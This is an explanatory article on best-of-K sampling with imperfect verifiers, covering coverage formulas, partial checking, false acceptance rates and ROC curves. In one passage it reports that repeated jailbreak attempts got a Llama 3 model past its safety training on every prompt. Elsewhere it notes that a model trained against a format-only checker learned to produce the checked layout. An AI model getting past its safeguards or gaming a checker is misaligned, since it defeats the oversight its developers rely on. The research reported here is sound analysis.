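# Best-of-K sampling with an imperfect verifier

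## What is best-of-K sampling, and what can be imperfect about the verifier?

Best-of-K sampling improves the accuracy of a language model's answers without retraining it. The model attempts the same task K times, a verifier judges the attempts, and one of them becomes the final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random (a setting called the temperature controls how random), so it may solve a problem on one attempt after failing on another. K can be 5 or 10,000. The method suits tasks with a definite right answer, such as programming, formal proof and mathematics. It is one form of *test-time scaling*, which means using more computation for answering instead of for training.

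Each of the K answers is a *candidate*. The *verifier* is whatever judges whether a candidate is correct, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a person, or another model. The *selector* is the rule for choosing which candidate to submit. It may use a verifier ("submit any program that passes the tests") or not ("submit the most common answer"), and some selectors abstain when no candidate looks good enough.

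Because the system can abstain, we need two measures of success. *Accuracy* is the share of all tasks that the system answers correctly, so an abstention counts as a failure. *Precision* is the share of submitted answers that are correct. If a system submits answers to 60 of 100 tasks and 45 are correct, its accuracy is 45% and its precision is 75%.

### Coverage of a single task

Let p be the *solve rate* of a task, the probability that a single candidate for it is correct. A candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the candidates are independent of one another, all K are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K, and the probability that at least one is correct is

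coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Coverage is usually called pass@K in benchmark reports. If a task has p = 0.1 and K = 20, all twenty candidates are wrong with probability 0.9^20 ≈ 0.122, so coverage is 0.878. Coverage would be 0.651 with ten candidates and 0.995 with fifty.

Coverage is the accuracy that a perfect verifier would deliver. On average, two of the same twenty candidates are correct, and about 27% of the time exactly one is. A selector that picks at random submits a correct answer with probability 0.1, the same as a single attempt. Coverage is 0.778 higher. This difference between coverage and the accuracy without selection is called the *oracle gap*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes accuracy as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the selector picks a correct one when one exists. Drawing more candidates raises the first factor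 but does not by itself raise the second, and can lower it.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which holds up well for repeated draws from one model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, examined five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. After adjusting for each problem's difficulty, they found a correlation of about 0.0007 between attempts in the same session.

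### The repeated-sampling experiments of 2024

Sampling many times and keeping one answer was already common in code generation when Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, systematically measured how far coverage rises with more samples. They used five benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level math word problems), MATH (harder math word problems), a set of problems for the proof checker Lean, CodeContests (programming contest problems), and SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must fix a real issue in an open-source code repository. They drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem, or 250 for SWE-bench Lite, where one candidate is a whole session of reading and editing files.

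| Model | Benchmark | Coverage with fewer candidates | Coverage with more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (K = 1) | 56% (K = 250) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (K = 1) | 7.1% (K = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (K = 1) | 57% (K = 10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (K = 100) | 98.44% (K = 10,000) |

The exceptions included the Pythia models, none of which solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues attributed this to how little code was in the models' training data.

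What these coverage figures mean in practice depends on the verifier available. For code and formal proofs, the tool that grades the benchmark can also serve as the verifier, so a rise in coverage is also a rise in accuracy as the benchmark measures it. For GSM8K and MATH, the researchers compared candidates with the answer key, which isn't available for new questions. With the selection methods they tried instead, including majority voting, accuracy levelled off far below coverage.

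A model that makes thousands of attempts at a numerical problem might sometimes reach the correct answer by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers and found more than 90% of them sound. Among the chains for problems with a solve rate of 10% or less, 11 of 15 were sound, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. This is reassuring about school-level arithmetic, but 15 chains are a small sample of the rare successes that matter most at large K.

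Coverage often followed exp(aK^b), with a and b fitted to each model and benchmark, so its logarithm shrank towards zero as a power of K. The fit was poorer on some tasks, especially the Lean problems.

### Why a benchmark climbs more slowly than the formula

That shape is odd because the formula for a single task gives a miss rate of (1 − p)^K. Each further candidate cuts this rate by the same factor, so it should decline exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the miss rate did decline exponentially on each problem, and that the power law appeared only in the average across problems.

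This happens because tasks differ in solve rate. Suppose a benchmark has an average solve rate of 0.1, but half of its tasks have p = 0.2 and the other half p = 0. Twenty candidates per task give an average coverage of 0.494, not 0.878, and unlimited sampling would raise it only to 0.5. Most draws on the solvable tasks come after a correct candidate has already been found, and draws on the other tasks never succeed. Bay and Yearick prove the general result from the fact that (1 − p)^K is a convex function of p, so its average over tasks is at least as large as its value at the average p. Putting the average solve rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K therefore gives an upper bound on average coverage. For K of 2 or more, the bound is exact only when every task has the same solve rate.

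Assuming that all problems are equally hard can greatly overstate coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, solves the MATH problems in the 2024 experiments 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar used each problem's measured solve rate instead and got 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A convenient way to describe unequal difficulty is the Beta distribution, which *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) applied to coverage curves early on. It gives solve rates between 0 and 1 a density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The mean is α/(α + β), and a small α piles up tasks near zero. Averaging the miss rate (1 − p)^K over this density simply adds K to the second exponent, so the share of tasks with no correct candidate is

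miss rate = B(α, β + K) / B(α, β),

where B, the beta function, is the integral of p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) from 0 to 1.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Bay and Yearick report a mean solve rate of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48 between two attempts at the same problem. The attempts are correlated because they share that problem's difficulty. For a Beta distribution, this correlation equals 1/(α + β + 1), so the two figures give an α of about 0.29 and a β of about 0.79. We can then compare the resulting curve with the measurements.

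| K | Coverage if all tasks had p = 0.27 | Coverage from the Beta distribution | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 79% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 94% | 98.4% |

Fitting a two-parameter Beta distribution removes most of the equal-difficulty formula's error. The Beta curve is still about four points too low at large K, which suggests that the benchmark has fewer nearly impossible problems than the fitted distribution implies.

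For large K, this miss rate falls as a power law, in proportion to K^(−α). After K draws, a task with a solve rate well above 1/K almost certainly has a correct candidate, so the misses come from tasks with solve rates around 1/K or lower. When the density near zero behaves like p^(α−1), the share of such tasks falls as K^(−α). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) makes this argument exact by substituting z = pK. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a benchmark follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of its solve rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero.

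In their experiments on jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety training by repeated attempts, the success rate against one Llama 3 model rose faster than any power law allows. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Later gains on a benchmark therefore take many more candidates. On a single task with p = 0.1, about seven further candidates halve the miss rate, however many have already been drawn. On a benchmark with α = 0.29, each halving requires multiplying the total number of candidates by roughly eleven.

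Neither curve reliably predicts coverage far beyond the data. Some tasks may have a solve rate of exactly zero, in which case coverage cannot exceed the share of tasks the model can solve. A Beta distribution cannot represent such a group. Some models also have a top solve rate far below 1, so *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes forecasts from a Beta distribution rescaled to a lower maximum. When Iyengar forecast coverage on MATH and CodeContests from 32 candidates per task out to 8,192, a plain power law missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the Beta model by 3.3.

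### Four ways in which verification falls short

Accuracy equals coverage only if the verifier checks every candidate for every task, tests everything that matters and makes no mistakes. A proof checker working on a correctly stated theorem comes close to meeting these conditions. Most other setups fall short in at least one of four ways.

**Unchecked candidates.** Reliable checking can be slow or expensive, so only some candidates may receive it. The share of candidates that a reliable verifier examines is the *checked fraction*, φ. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran Google's model on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. An AI check filtered the candidate solutions before human experts judged the rest, so any correct solution it discarded never reached the experts.

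**Tasks without a verifier.** Of the five benchmarks in the 2024 experiments, the three made of code or formal proofs have automatic verifiers, and the two made of word problems do not. Bay and Yearick consider the lack of a verifier typical outside research. A checked fraction can also be defined here, as the share of tasks that have a verifier, but sampling more candidates for a task without one does not make it checkable.

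**Untested properties.** A verifier may check every candidate but test only part of what makes an answer good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, for reasons that included poor code quality. Those patches count as verifier errors if "correct" means fit to merge, but not if it means passing the tests. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a checker can confirm one value that an answer reads off a chart, but no reliable verdict is available on the whole answer.

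A verifier can also misjudge the property it tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. They ran those suites eleven times and took the majority verdict, which helps when results vary between runs but not when no test covers a property. Other errors recur on every run. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct, in some cases because the problem allowed several correct outputs and the tests accepted only one.

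Two rates describe a noisy verifier. The *true acceptance rate*, τ, is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate, and the *false acceptance rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Human reviewers also have these rates. METR gave maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without saying where the patches came from, and the maintainers accepted 68%. If every merged patch counts as correct, τ was 0.68 for these expert reviewers, though they lacked their usual automated checks and were reviewing code from an earlier state of the project.

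## How much is recovered when only some candidates or tasks are checked?

Suppose a group of mathematicians has time to read 10 of the 20 candidate proofs for each problem, and a software company also has 20 candidate programs for each task but has tests for only half of its tasks. The checked fraction φ is 0.5 for both. If every task has a solve rate of 0.1 and nobody submits unchecked work, the mathematicians get a correct proof for 65% of their problems, while the company gets a correct program for only 44% of its tasks.

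These figures are calculated from the definitions of solve rate and coverage, not measured in experiments. They assume that the verifier makes no mistakes and that what it checks is chosen at random.

### Checking some of the candidates

Suppose that a model produces K candidates for a task and the verifier examines m = φK of them, picked at random. The system submits a candidate that passes, and abstains if none does. A random pick takes no account of quality, so the m checked candidates are no better or worse than m fresh attempts. All of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^m, which gives

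accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

Precision is 100%, because only correct candidates pass. With p = 0.1, K = 20 and half the candidates checked, accuracy is 0.651, which is the coverage of the ten checked candidates alone.

Checking ten of the twenty candidates at random still recovers about three quarters of the full coverage of 0.878, because a task often has more than one correct candidate. If only one is correct, the ten checks include it with probability 0.5. If two are correct, the probability of checking at least one of them is 0.763, and if three are correct it is 0.895. Averaging over all possible numbers of correct candidates gives 0.651 again.

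The formula contains m but not K, so generating more candidates does not help if the number of random checks stays the same. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model of a system that screens K records using few resources and verifies B of them. If the system picks the B records at random, each one is useful with probability p, whatever K is.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports experiments on DeepMind's programming system, AlphaCode. To match the conditions of programming contests, the paper uses 10@k, the share of problems solved when the system draws k programs but submits only ten to the hidden tests. When the ten were picked at random, this share stayed flat as k grew, while coverage kept rising.

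### The value of an unchecked fallback

Instead of abstaining when all m checks fail, the system can submit a random candidate that the verifier has not examined. If every task has the same solve rate, this fallback is correct with probability p, and the failures before it make no difference. Accuracy becomes

1 − (1 − p)^m + (1 − p)^m · p = 1 − (1 − p)^(m+1), for m below K.

If every checked candidate fails, the fallback is to submit an unchecked one. This raises accuracy by exactly as much as one more check would, from 0.651 to 0.686 in the example. It also makes the last check unnecessary, because after K − 1 failures the system can submit the remaining candidate unchecked and still reach full coverage. Once the verifier has checked all K candidates, the fallback adds nothing because none are left unchecked.

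Zhang and colleagues prove a closely related result for a set of K candidates that contains exactly one correct answer. After q perfect checks and a final guess, the chance of success is (q + 1)/K. The checks find the answer with probability q/K, and the guess adds 1/K. With 64 candidates, it takes 60 checks to raise that chance above 95%. Accuracy rises linearly with the fraction checked because only one candidate is correct.

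The fallback lowers precision from 1 to 0.686 in the example, because a system that always submits an answer has a precision equal to its accuracy. Out of 100 tasks, the abstaining system submits about 65 answers, all correct. The fallback adds about 35 answers, of which only 3 or 4 are correct.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong submission does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, a fallback that is correct with probability r is worthwhile only if r > c(1 − r). With r = 0.1, c must be below 1/9. On a benchmark that does not penalize wrong answers, c is zero and the system should always submit. A mathematician who must read every submitted proof would probably prefer the system to abstain.

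### When tasks differ in difficulty

When a task's solve rate is unknown, ten failed checks are evidence that the task is hard, which makes the unchecked candidates less promising. If the solve rate is known to be 0.1, the same failures don't change the odds for the unchecked candidates.

The Beta distribution makes this easy to calculate. The probability of m failures at a given solve rate is (1 − p)^m, and multiplying the Beta density by it gives a density proportional to

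p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β+m−1).

After m failed checks, a task's success rate follows another Beta distribution, with β + m in place of β. Its mean, α/(α + β + m), is the probability that the fallback is correct. The fallback still adds as much as one more check would, but each further check adds less than it would if all tasks were equally hard.

With α = 0.3 and β = 2.7, the average solve rate stays at 0.1, but many tasks become nearly impossible. The table is for K larger than 20, so an unchecked candidate is always available.

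| Checks per task | Accuracy if every task has p = 0.1, abstaining | Accuracy with Beta(0.3, 2.7), abstaining | Chance that the fallback is correct, Beta | Accuracy with the fallback, Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.391 | 0.023 | 0.405 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.013 | 0.497 |

On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, the fallback after ten failures produces about 42 wrong answers for every correct one, compared with 9 when all tasks are equally hard. It raises accuracy by only 0.014 and lowers precision from 1 to 0.405. When checks are limited, the case for abstaining on such a benchmark is therefore stronger than one would expect from the average solve rate.

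When K is large, the miss rate falls roughly as m^(−α), so checking only a fraction φ of the candidates multiplies it by about φ^(−α). With α = 0.3, checking half of the candidates raises the miss rate by a factor of 1.23, and checking a tenth roughly doubles it. This approximation is less accurate at K = 20, where the exact factor for checking half is 1.19.

These factors do not depend on K once K is large. If all tasks had the same solve rate p, the factor would instead be (1 − p)^(−(1−φ)K), which grows without limit as K increases. With p = 0.1, checking half the candidates would multiply the miss rate by 2.9 at K = 20 and by about 38,000 at K = 200, although at K = 200 the miss rate would be tiny whether half or all of the candidates were checked.

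Measured coverage curves can test the rule, because checking m randomly chosen candidates gives the same accuracy as generating only m candidates and checking them all. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, checking 10 of 100 candidates would leave 39% of problems unsolved, compared with 17% if all 100 were checked. This is a factor of 2.3, while the fitted Beta distribution with α = 0.29 implies a factor of 1.9. Checking 100 of 10,000 would leave 17% unsolved, compared with 1.6% if all were checked, which is a factor of 11 rather than the rule's 3.8. Later checks reduce the unsolved share more than the rule predicts because the fitted distribution overstates the number of nearly impossible problems.

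Results for Codex 12B, an early OpenAI code model, differ from the Beta curve in the opposite direction. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* lists its success rates on the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, as 4.14% with one attempt, 9.65% with five and 25.02% with 1,000. If all the problems were equally hard, five attempts would give 19% and 1,000 would solve nearly all of them. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two figures predicts about 30% for 1,000 attempts, which is much closer but still too high. For this model, checking a random 5 of 1,000 candidates, or 0.5%, would recover more than a third of the coverage from checking all 1,000.

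### Checking some of the tasks

Now suppose that the verifier examines all K candidates for a fraction φ of the tasks and none for the others. It recovers the full coverage C on the tasks it can check. On the rest, the system must use a selector that works without a verifier. If A is the accuracy of that selector, then

accuracy = φC + (1 − φ)A.

On tasks without a verifier, submitting a random candidate gives an accuracy of A = p, and abstaining gives A = 0. If p = 0.1, K = 20 and half the tasks have a verifier, overall accuracy is 0.489 when the system submits a random candidate on the other half and 0.439 when it abstains on them. Abstaining keeps precision at 1, while submitting random candidates lowers it to 0.521, assuming the system still abstains when every checked candidate fails.

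The next table compares the two ways of checking a fraction φ. All columns use K = 20 and an average solve rate of 0.1. If no candidate has passed, the system submits a random unchecked candidate when it has one, except in the second column.

| φ | Some candidates, p = 0.1, abstaining | Some candidates, p = 0.1 | Some tasks, p = 0.1 | Some candidates, Beta(0.3, 2.7) | Some tasks, Beta(0.3, 2.7) |
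|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.178 | 0.217 | 0.139 |
| 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.651 | 0.686 | 0.489 | 0.405 | 0.295 |
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

Both arrangements use the same number of checks. For 1,000 tasks and φ = 0.5, the verifier makes 10,000 checks whether it examines ten candidates for every task or twenty candidates for 500 tasks. Spreading the checks over every task yields more verified answers because checks on the same task have diminishing returns. With p = 0.1, the first check on a task adds 0.1 to its chance of success, the tenth adds 0.039 and the twentieth adds 0.014. Ten checks for every task yield about 651 verified answers, while twenty checks for half of them yield about 439.

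Checking half the tasks recovers half of the oracle gap, while checking half the candidates, with the fallback, recovers 75% of it when all tasks are equally hard. With the Beta distribution, the gap is only half as large (0.39 instead of 0.78), and checking half the candidates recovers 78% of it. Much of the coverage then comes from easier tasks, which tend to yield a correct candidate within the first few checks.

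Sampling more candidates also affects the two arrangements differently. Suppose K rises from 20 to 200 while φ stays at 0.1. If φ is the fraction of candidates checked, the verifier now makes 20 checks per task instead of 2, and accuracy with the fallback rises from 0.271 to 0.891. If φ is the fraction of tasks checked, accuracy rises only from 0.178 to 0.190. As K grows, checking any fixed fraction of the candidates eventually solves every task with a solve rate above zero, but checking a fixed fraction of the tasks limits accuracy to φ + (1 − φ)p even if every task is solvable. This limit is 0.55 for φ = 0.5 and p = 0.1.

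A team that can choose how to distribute its checks should therefore spread them across tasks if it doesn't know which tasks or candidates are promising. Often it can't choose, because a task without a test suite or a formal statement may have no reliable verifier, no matter how much the team spends or how many checks it saves on other tasks.

### Which tasks have a verifier

The straight line between φ = 0 and φ = 1 holds when tasks with a verifier are typical of all tasks. In general, the gain is φ times the average oracle gap on the tasks with a verifier. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) calls a task *recoverable* if the answer submitted by default is wrong but another candidate is correct. With a perfect verifier, its formula for the gain reduces to the same quantity, written as the share of tasks that are both recoverable and checkable.

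In Hu's measurements, a Qwen model produced 2,888 sets of five candidates on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The first candidate was correct in 72.33% of the sets and at least one was correct in 84.07%, so a perfect verifier could recover 11.74%. It would make no difference on the other 88%, where the first candidate was already correct or all five were wrong. Checking a random half of the sets would add about 5.9 percentage points on average, but a deliberately chosen half could add anywhere from zero to the full 11.74 points, depending on how many recoverable sets it included.

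Formal proof is a real example of a setting where the checkable tasks are not typical. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses 630 competition mathematics problems, with eight responses from a model to each. A second model then tries to prove a formal version of a candidate answer in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof within eight attempts, the system submits that answer. Otherwise it submits the most common answer among the eight responses.

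Lean was close to a perfect verifier here. Only 0.7–1.2% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and these errors occurred because some formal statements did not match the original problem. The gains over majority voting varied by model. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to as much as 59.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, and from 68.4% to at most 70.8% for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3.5-9B already reached 94.1% with voting and gained only 0.2–0.6 percentage points.

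Part of the reason is that the strongest model had at most 5.9 points left to gain. The study also found that the problems with proofs were mostly ones this model already answered consistently. A proof for such a problem usually confirms the answer that would have won the vote anyway. Proving more problems would raise φ, but it would improve accuracy only where the vote was wrong.

### Experiments in which the checks are not random or not free

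Most systems that check only some candidates do not pick them at random. AlphaCode, for example, first discards programs that fail the example tests in the problem statement. With this filter and ten submissions per problem, its largest model solved 16.9% of validation problems from 1,000 samples and 31.8% from a million. Only the ten submissions were checked in both cases, but the larger pool gave the filter more programs to choose from.

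Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, varied the checked fraction more directly. They filtered candidates with public tests and measured success as they changed the number of candidates and the number of programs the system could submit. They also compared candidates from one version of a model with candidates pooled from five versions. With 250 candidates, pooling raised coverage on hard LiveCodeBench problems by 3.3%, but only part of this gain remained when the system could submit fewer programs, even with the filter. If the programs to check were picked at random, drawing them from a pool of 250 would be no better than drawing them from a smaller pool.

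A learned score can replace a filter for choosing which candidates to check. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) ranked candidates with a reward model, which takes little compute to estimate how good an answer is, and checked the highest-scoring ones. They included only problems for which at least one of 512 samples was correct. In mathematics, checking the top 155 of 266 candidates succeeded in 74.4% of trials. In programming, checking the top 32 of 426 succeeded in 88.0%.

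The programming system thus did better with 7.5% checked than the mathematics system did with 58%. We can't tell from these two results alone how much of the success came from the ranking, because 32 random checks would also succeed 88% of the time if every programming problem had a solve rate of 6.4%. The benefit of a ranking depends on how quickly the chance of being correct falls from the top of the list to the bottom. For this reason, *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI-driven discovery, finds no universal formula for how many candidates to generate and how many to verify.

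More checking can lower accuracy when checks share a budget with generation. *JOVE* (2026) studies systems that split a task into steps and assign each step to one of several models. The verifier is imperfect, and its verdicts help the system learn which models are reliable. The study's baseline checked each step at random with a fixed probability. Accuracy was highest when that probability was 0.8 and lower at 0.9 and 1.0. Rare checks gave the system too little feedback to learn from, and frequent checks used money that could have paid for more capable models. With free checks and a perfect verifier, accuracy would never fall as the checked fraction rose.

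## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

A verifier that examines every candidate can still accept wrong ones and reject correct ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct candidates (τ = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). However many candidates the model generates, accuracy then stays below 0.667 on a task with a solve rate of 0.1 and below 0.154 on a task with a solve rate of 0.01.

### The success formula

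Consider a selector that submits a random accepted candidate and abstains if the verifier accepts none. Iyengar describes each candidate by two probabilities:

- a = τp is the probability that the candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s = τp + f(1 − p) is the probability that the verifier accepts it, correct or not.

Choosing at random among accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling all K and submitting the first one that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects the first i − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one with probability (1 − s)^(i−1) · a. Adding this up for i from 1 to K gives

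accuracy = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^K).

The factor in parentheses on the right is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. It approaches 1 as K grows, so accuracy approaches a ceiling of a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The ratio a/s is also the precision of the system's submissions on that task at every K, because the system submits only accepted candidates.

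| K | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Accuracy, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Accuracy, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.344 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.630 | 0.182 | 0.108 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.153 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.667 | above 0.999 | 0.154 |

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. A candidate with p = 0.1 starts with odds of 1 to 9 of being correct. Acceptance multiplies these odds by τ/f, which is 18 here, giving 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.667. With p = 0.01, the same verifier raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, or a probability of about 0.15. For a ceiling of 0.9 on that harder task, f would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.001.

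*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same formula to separate the effects of the two kinds of error. If the verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, accuracy is 1 − (1 − τp)^K, which still approaches 1 as K grows, so false rejections only increase the number of candidates needed. With p = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the system needs 41 candidates to reach the accuracy that a perfect verifier reaches with 20. False acceptances limit the accuracy the system can reach, however many candidates it generates.

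False rejections leave the ceiling unchanged only when the false acceptance rate f is zero. When f is above zero, they lower the ceiling because it depends on the ratio τ/f. Halving τ from 0.9 to 0.45 in the first example lowers the ceiling from 0.667 to 0.5.

A false acceptance rate of 5% would be very good for some learned verifiers. The same study tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The model accepted 69% of wrong steps and rejected 4% of correct ones. Retraining it on pairs of correct and wrong steps cut false acceptances to 47% and raised false rejections to 13%. These per-step rates can't be used directly in the formula, because a wrong solution with several steps gives the verifier several chances to detect an error.

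### Why a small trial can look reassuring

A false acceptance lowers accuracy only if the wrong candidate displaces a correct one that the system would otherwise have submitted, which cannot happen with a single candidate. With two candidates, the loss compared with a verifier that makes no false acceptances is a · f(1 − p), or 0.004 in the example with p = 0.1. The loss grows to 0.03 at K = 5 and 0.22 at K = 20. Iyengar proves that the loss never exceeds K · f(1 − p), so when K is small, the accuracy curve is almost the same as if f were zero.

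Precision, the share of submitted answers that are correct, shows the problem at a smaller K. In the example, one third of the submitted answers are wrong even at K = 1, so a team running a small trial should count wrong submissions as well as correct ones.

False rejections matter most when K is small. At K = 1, a verifier that can only accept or abstain lowers accuracy from p to τp. In Iyengar's data on a code-repair agent, a model judged each patch without running it. Submitting only the patches the model rated above 0.5 lowered the single-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The system could avoid this loss by submitting a rejected candidate when the verifier accepts none. This adds (1 − s)^K · p(1 − τ)/(1 − s) to accuracy. In the example, it restores the full 0.1 lost at K = 1 but adds less than 0.001 at K = 20.

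On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, precision also falls as K grows. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.01, with the same verifier. Raising K from 1 to 20 increases accuracy from 0.050 to 0.369 but lowers precision from 0.512 to 0.448. The system submits answers for more of the hard tasks, and most of those answers are wrong.

For the same reason, an answer that passes only after many rejections deserves less trust. In this mixed benchmark, an answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 51% of the time. If the verifier rejects 49 candidates and accepts the fiftieth, that answer is correct 17% of the time, because so many rejections suggest that the task is one of the hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in real data. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier and found more false acceptances among problems that had needed more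 attempts. Model judges underestimated the problem.

The false acceptance rate can also vary between tasks. If it is zero on half of them and 0.1 on the other half, the average ceiling at p = 0.1 is 0.75, compared with 0.667 when f is 0.05 everywhere. On the CodeContests programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most tasks but many for a few. Putting an average error rate into the formula would underestimate the average ceiling for such a verifier.

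### An experiment with flipped verdicts

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured these losses with a verifier whose error rate was known exactly. A one-billion-parameter model produced 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A program compared each answer with the correct one, then reversed its verdict with a fixed probability ε, so the verifier had τ = 1 − ε and f = ε.

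Accuracy was 0.209 without selection, and coverage at K = 32 was 0.772. The values in the last column below are calculated by averaging the success formula over a Beta distribution of solve rates that matches those two figures.

| Verifier | Accuracy of best-of-32 | Oracle gap recovered | Success formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.772 | 100% | 0.77 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% | 0.52 |
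| 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 | 14% | 0.32 |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 0.211 | about 0% | 0.21 |
| Checks only the format | 0.213 | about 1% | not calculated |

The formula comes within about three percentage points of every result. It would do much worse if we ignored how much questions differ in difficulty. If we assumed a solve rate of 0.209 for every question, it would predict 0.70 for the verifier with 10% of its verdicts flipped. The verifier's errors do most of their damage on hard questions, where even a few false acceptances outnumber the correct answers.

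The format-only verifier accepted any answer with the required layout. On GSM8K's test questions, Hou found that 94.2% of the model's answers had this layout, including essentially all the correct ones and 93% of the wrong ones. The verifier's τ was therefore close to 1, but selecting from the accepted answers raised accuracy only from 18.3% to 19.4%.

The same errors did less harm when Hou used the verifier to train the model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that an error-free verifier produced. Training averages over many verdicts, and random flips still leave correct answers with a higher average reward than wrong ones. The training method also rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which cancels the average shift and shrinkage the flips cause. Selection submits one answer based on one verdict, so it can't average out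 errors in this way.

Training with the format-only verifier achieved only 16–30% of the improvement. The verifier's errors were systematic, so averaging did not remove them, and the model learned to produce the layout it checked for. The comparison is limited because Hou ran the error-free version only once, and because random flips may be a poor imitation of a learned verifier that makes the same mistake on many similar answers.

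### Stricter thresholds and the ROC curve

Many verifiers give a score, and the user chooses the acceptance threshold. A higher threshold lowers both τ and f. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) shows this trade-off by plotting τ against f for every threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve to compare two ways of selecting an answer to a single question. *Rejection sampling* draws candidates until one scores above a threshold, so its accuracy is a/s and it needs 1/s draws on average. The paper's version of best-of-K draws K candidates and submits the highest-scoring one.

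A line from the origin to a point on the ROC curve has slope τ/f, the ratio that sets the ceiling. As the threshold rises, the point moves towards the origin, and the slope of this line approaches the slope of the curve itself. Writing m for the slope of the curve at the origin, rejection sampling approaches

limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p).

Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-K has the same limit. The accept-or-reject verifier in the first example fits this result because its ROC curve starts as a straight line with slope 18, which gives a limit of 0.667. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 1.

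Rejection sampling can get closer to the limit for the same average number of draws, because it stops as soon as a candidate scores high enough, while best-of-K always draws K. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-K when the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. A higher score then always indicates an equal or better chance of being correct. In their experiments on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rejection sampling did better at small numbers of draws, but the advantage disappeared at larger ones.

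### Why early gains do not reveal the limit

With two candidates, best-of-K succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and gets the higher score. The probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Best-of-2 accuracy is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUC.

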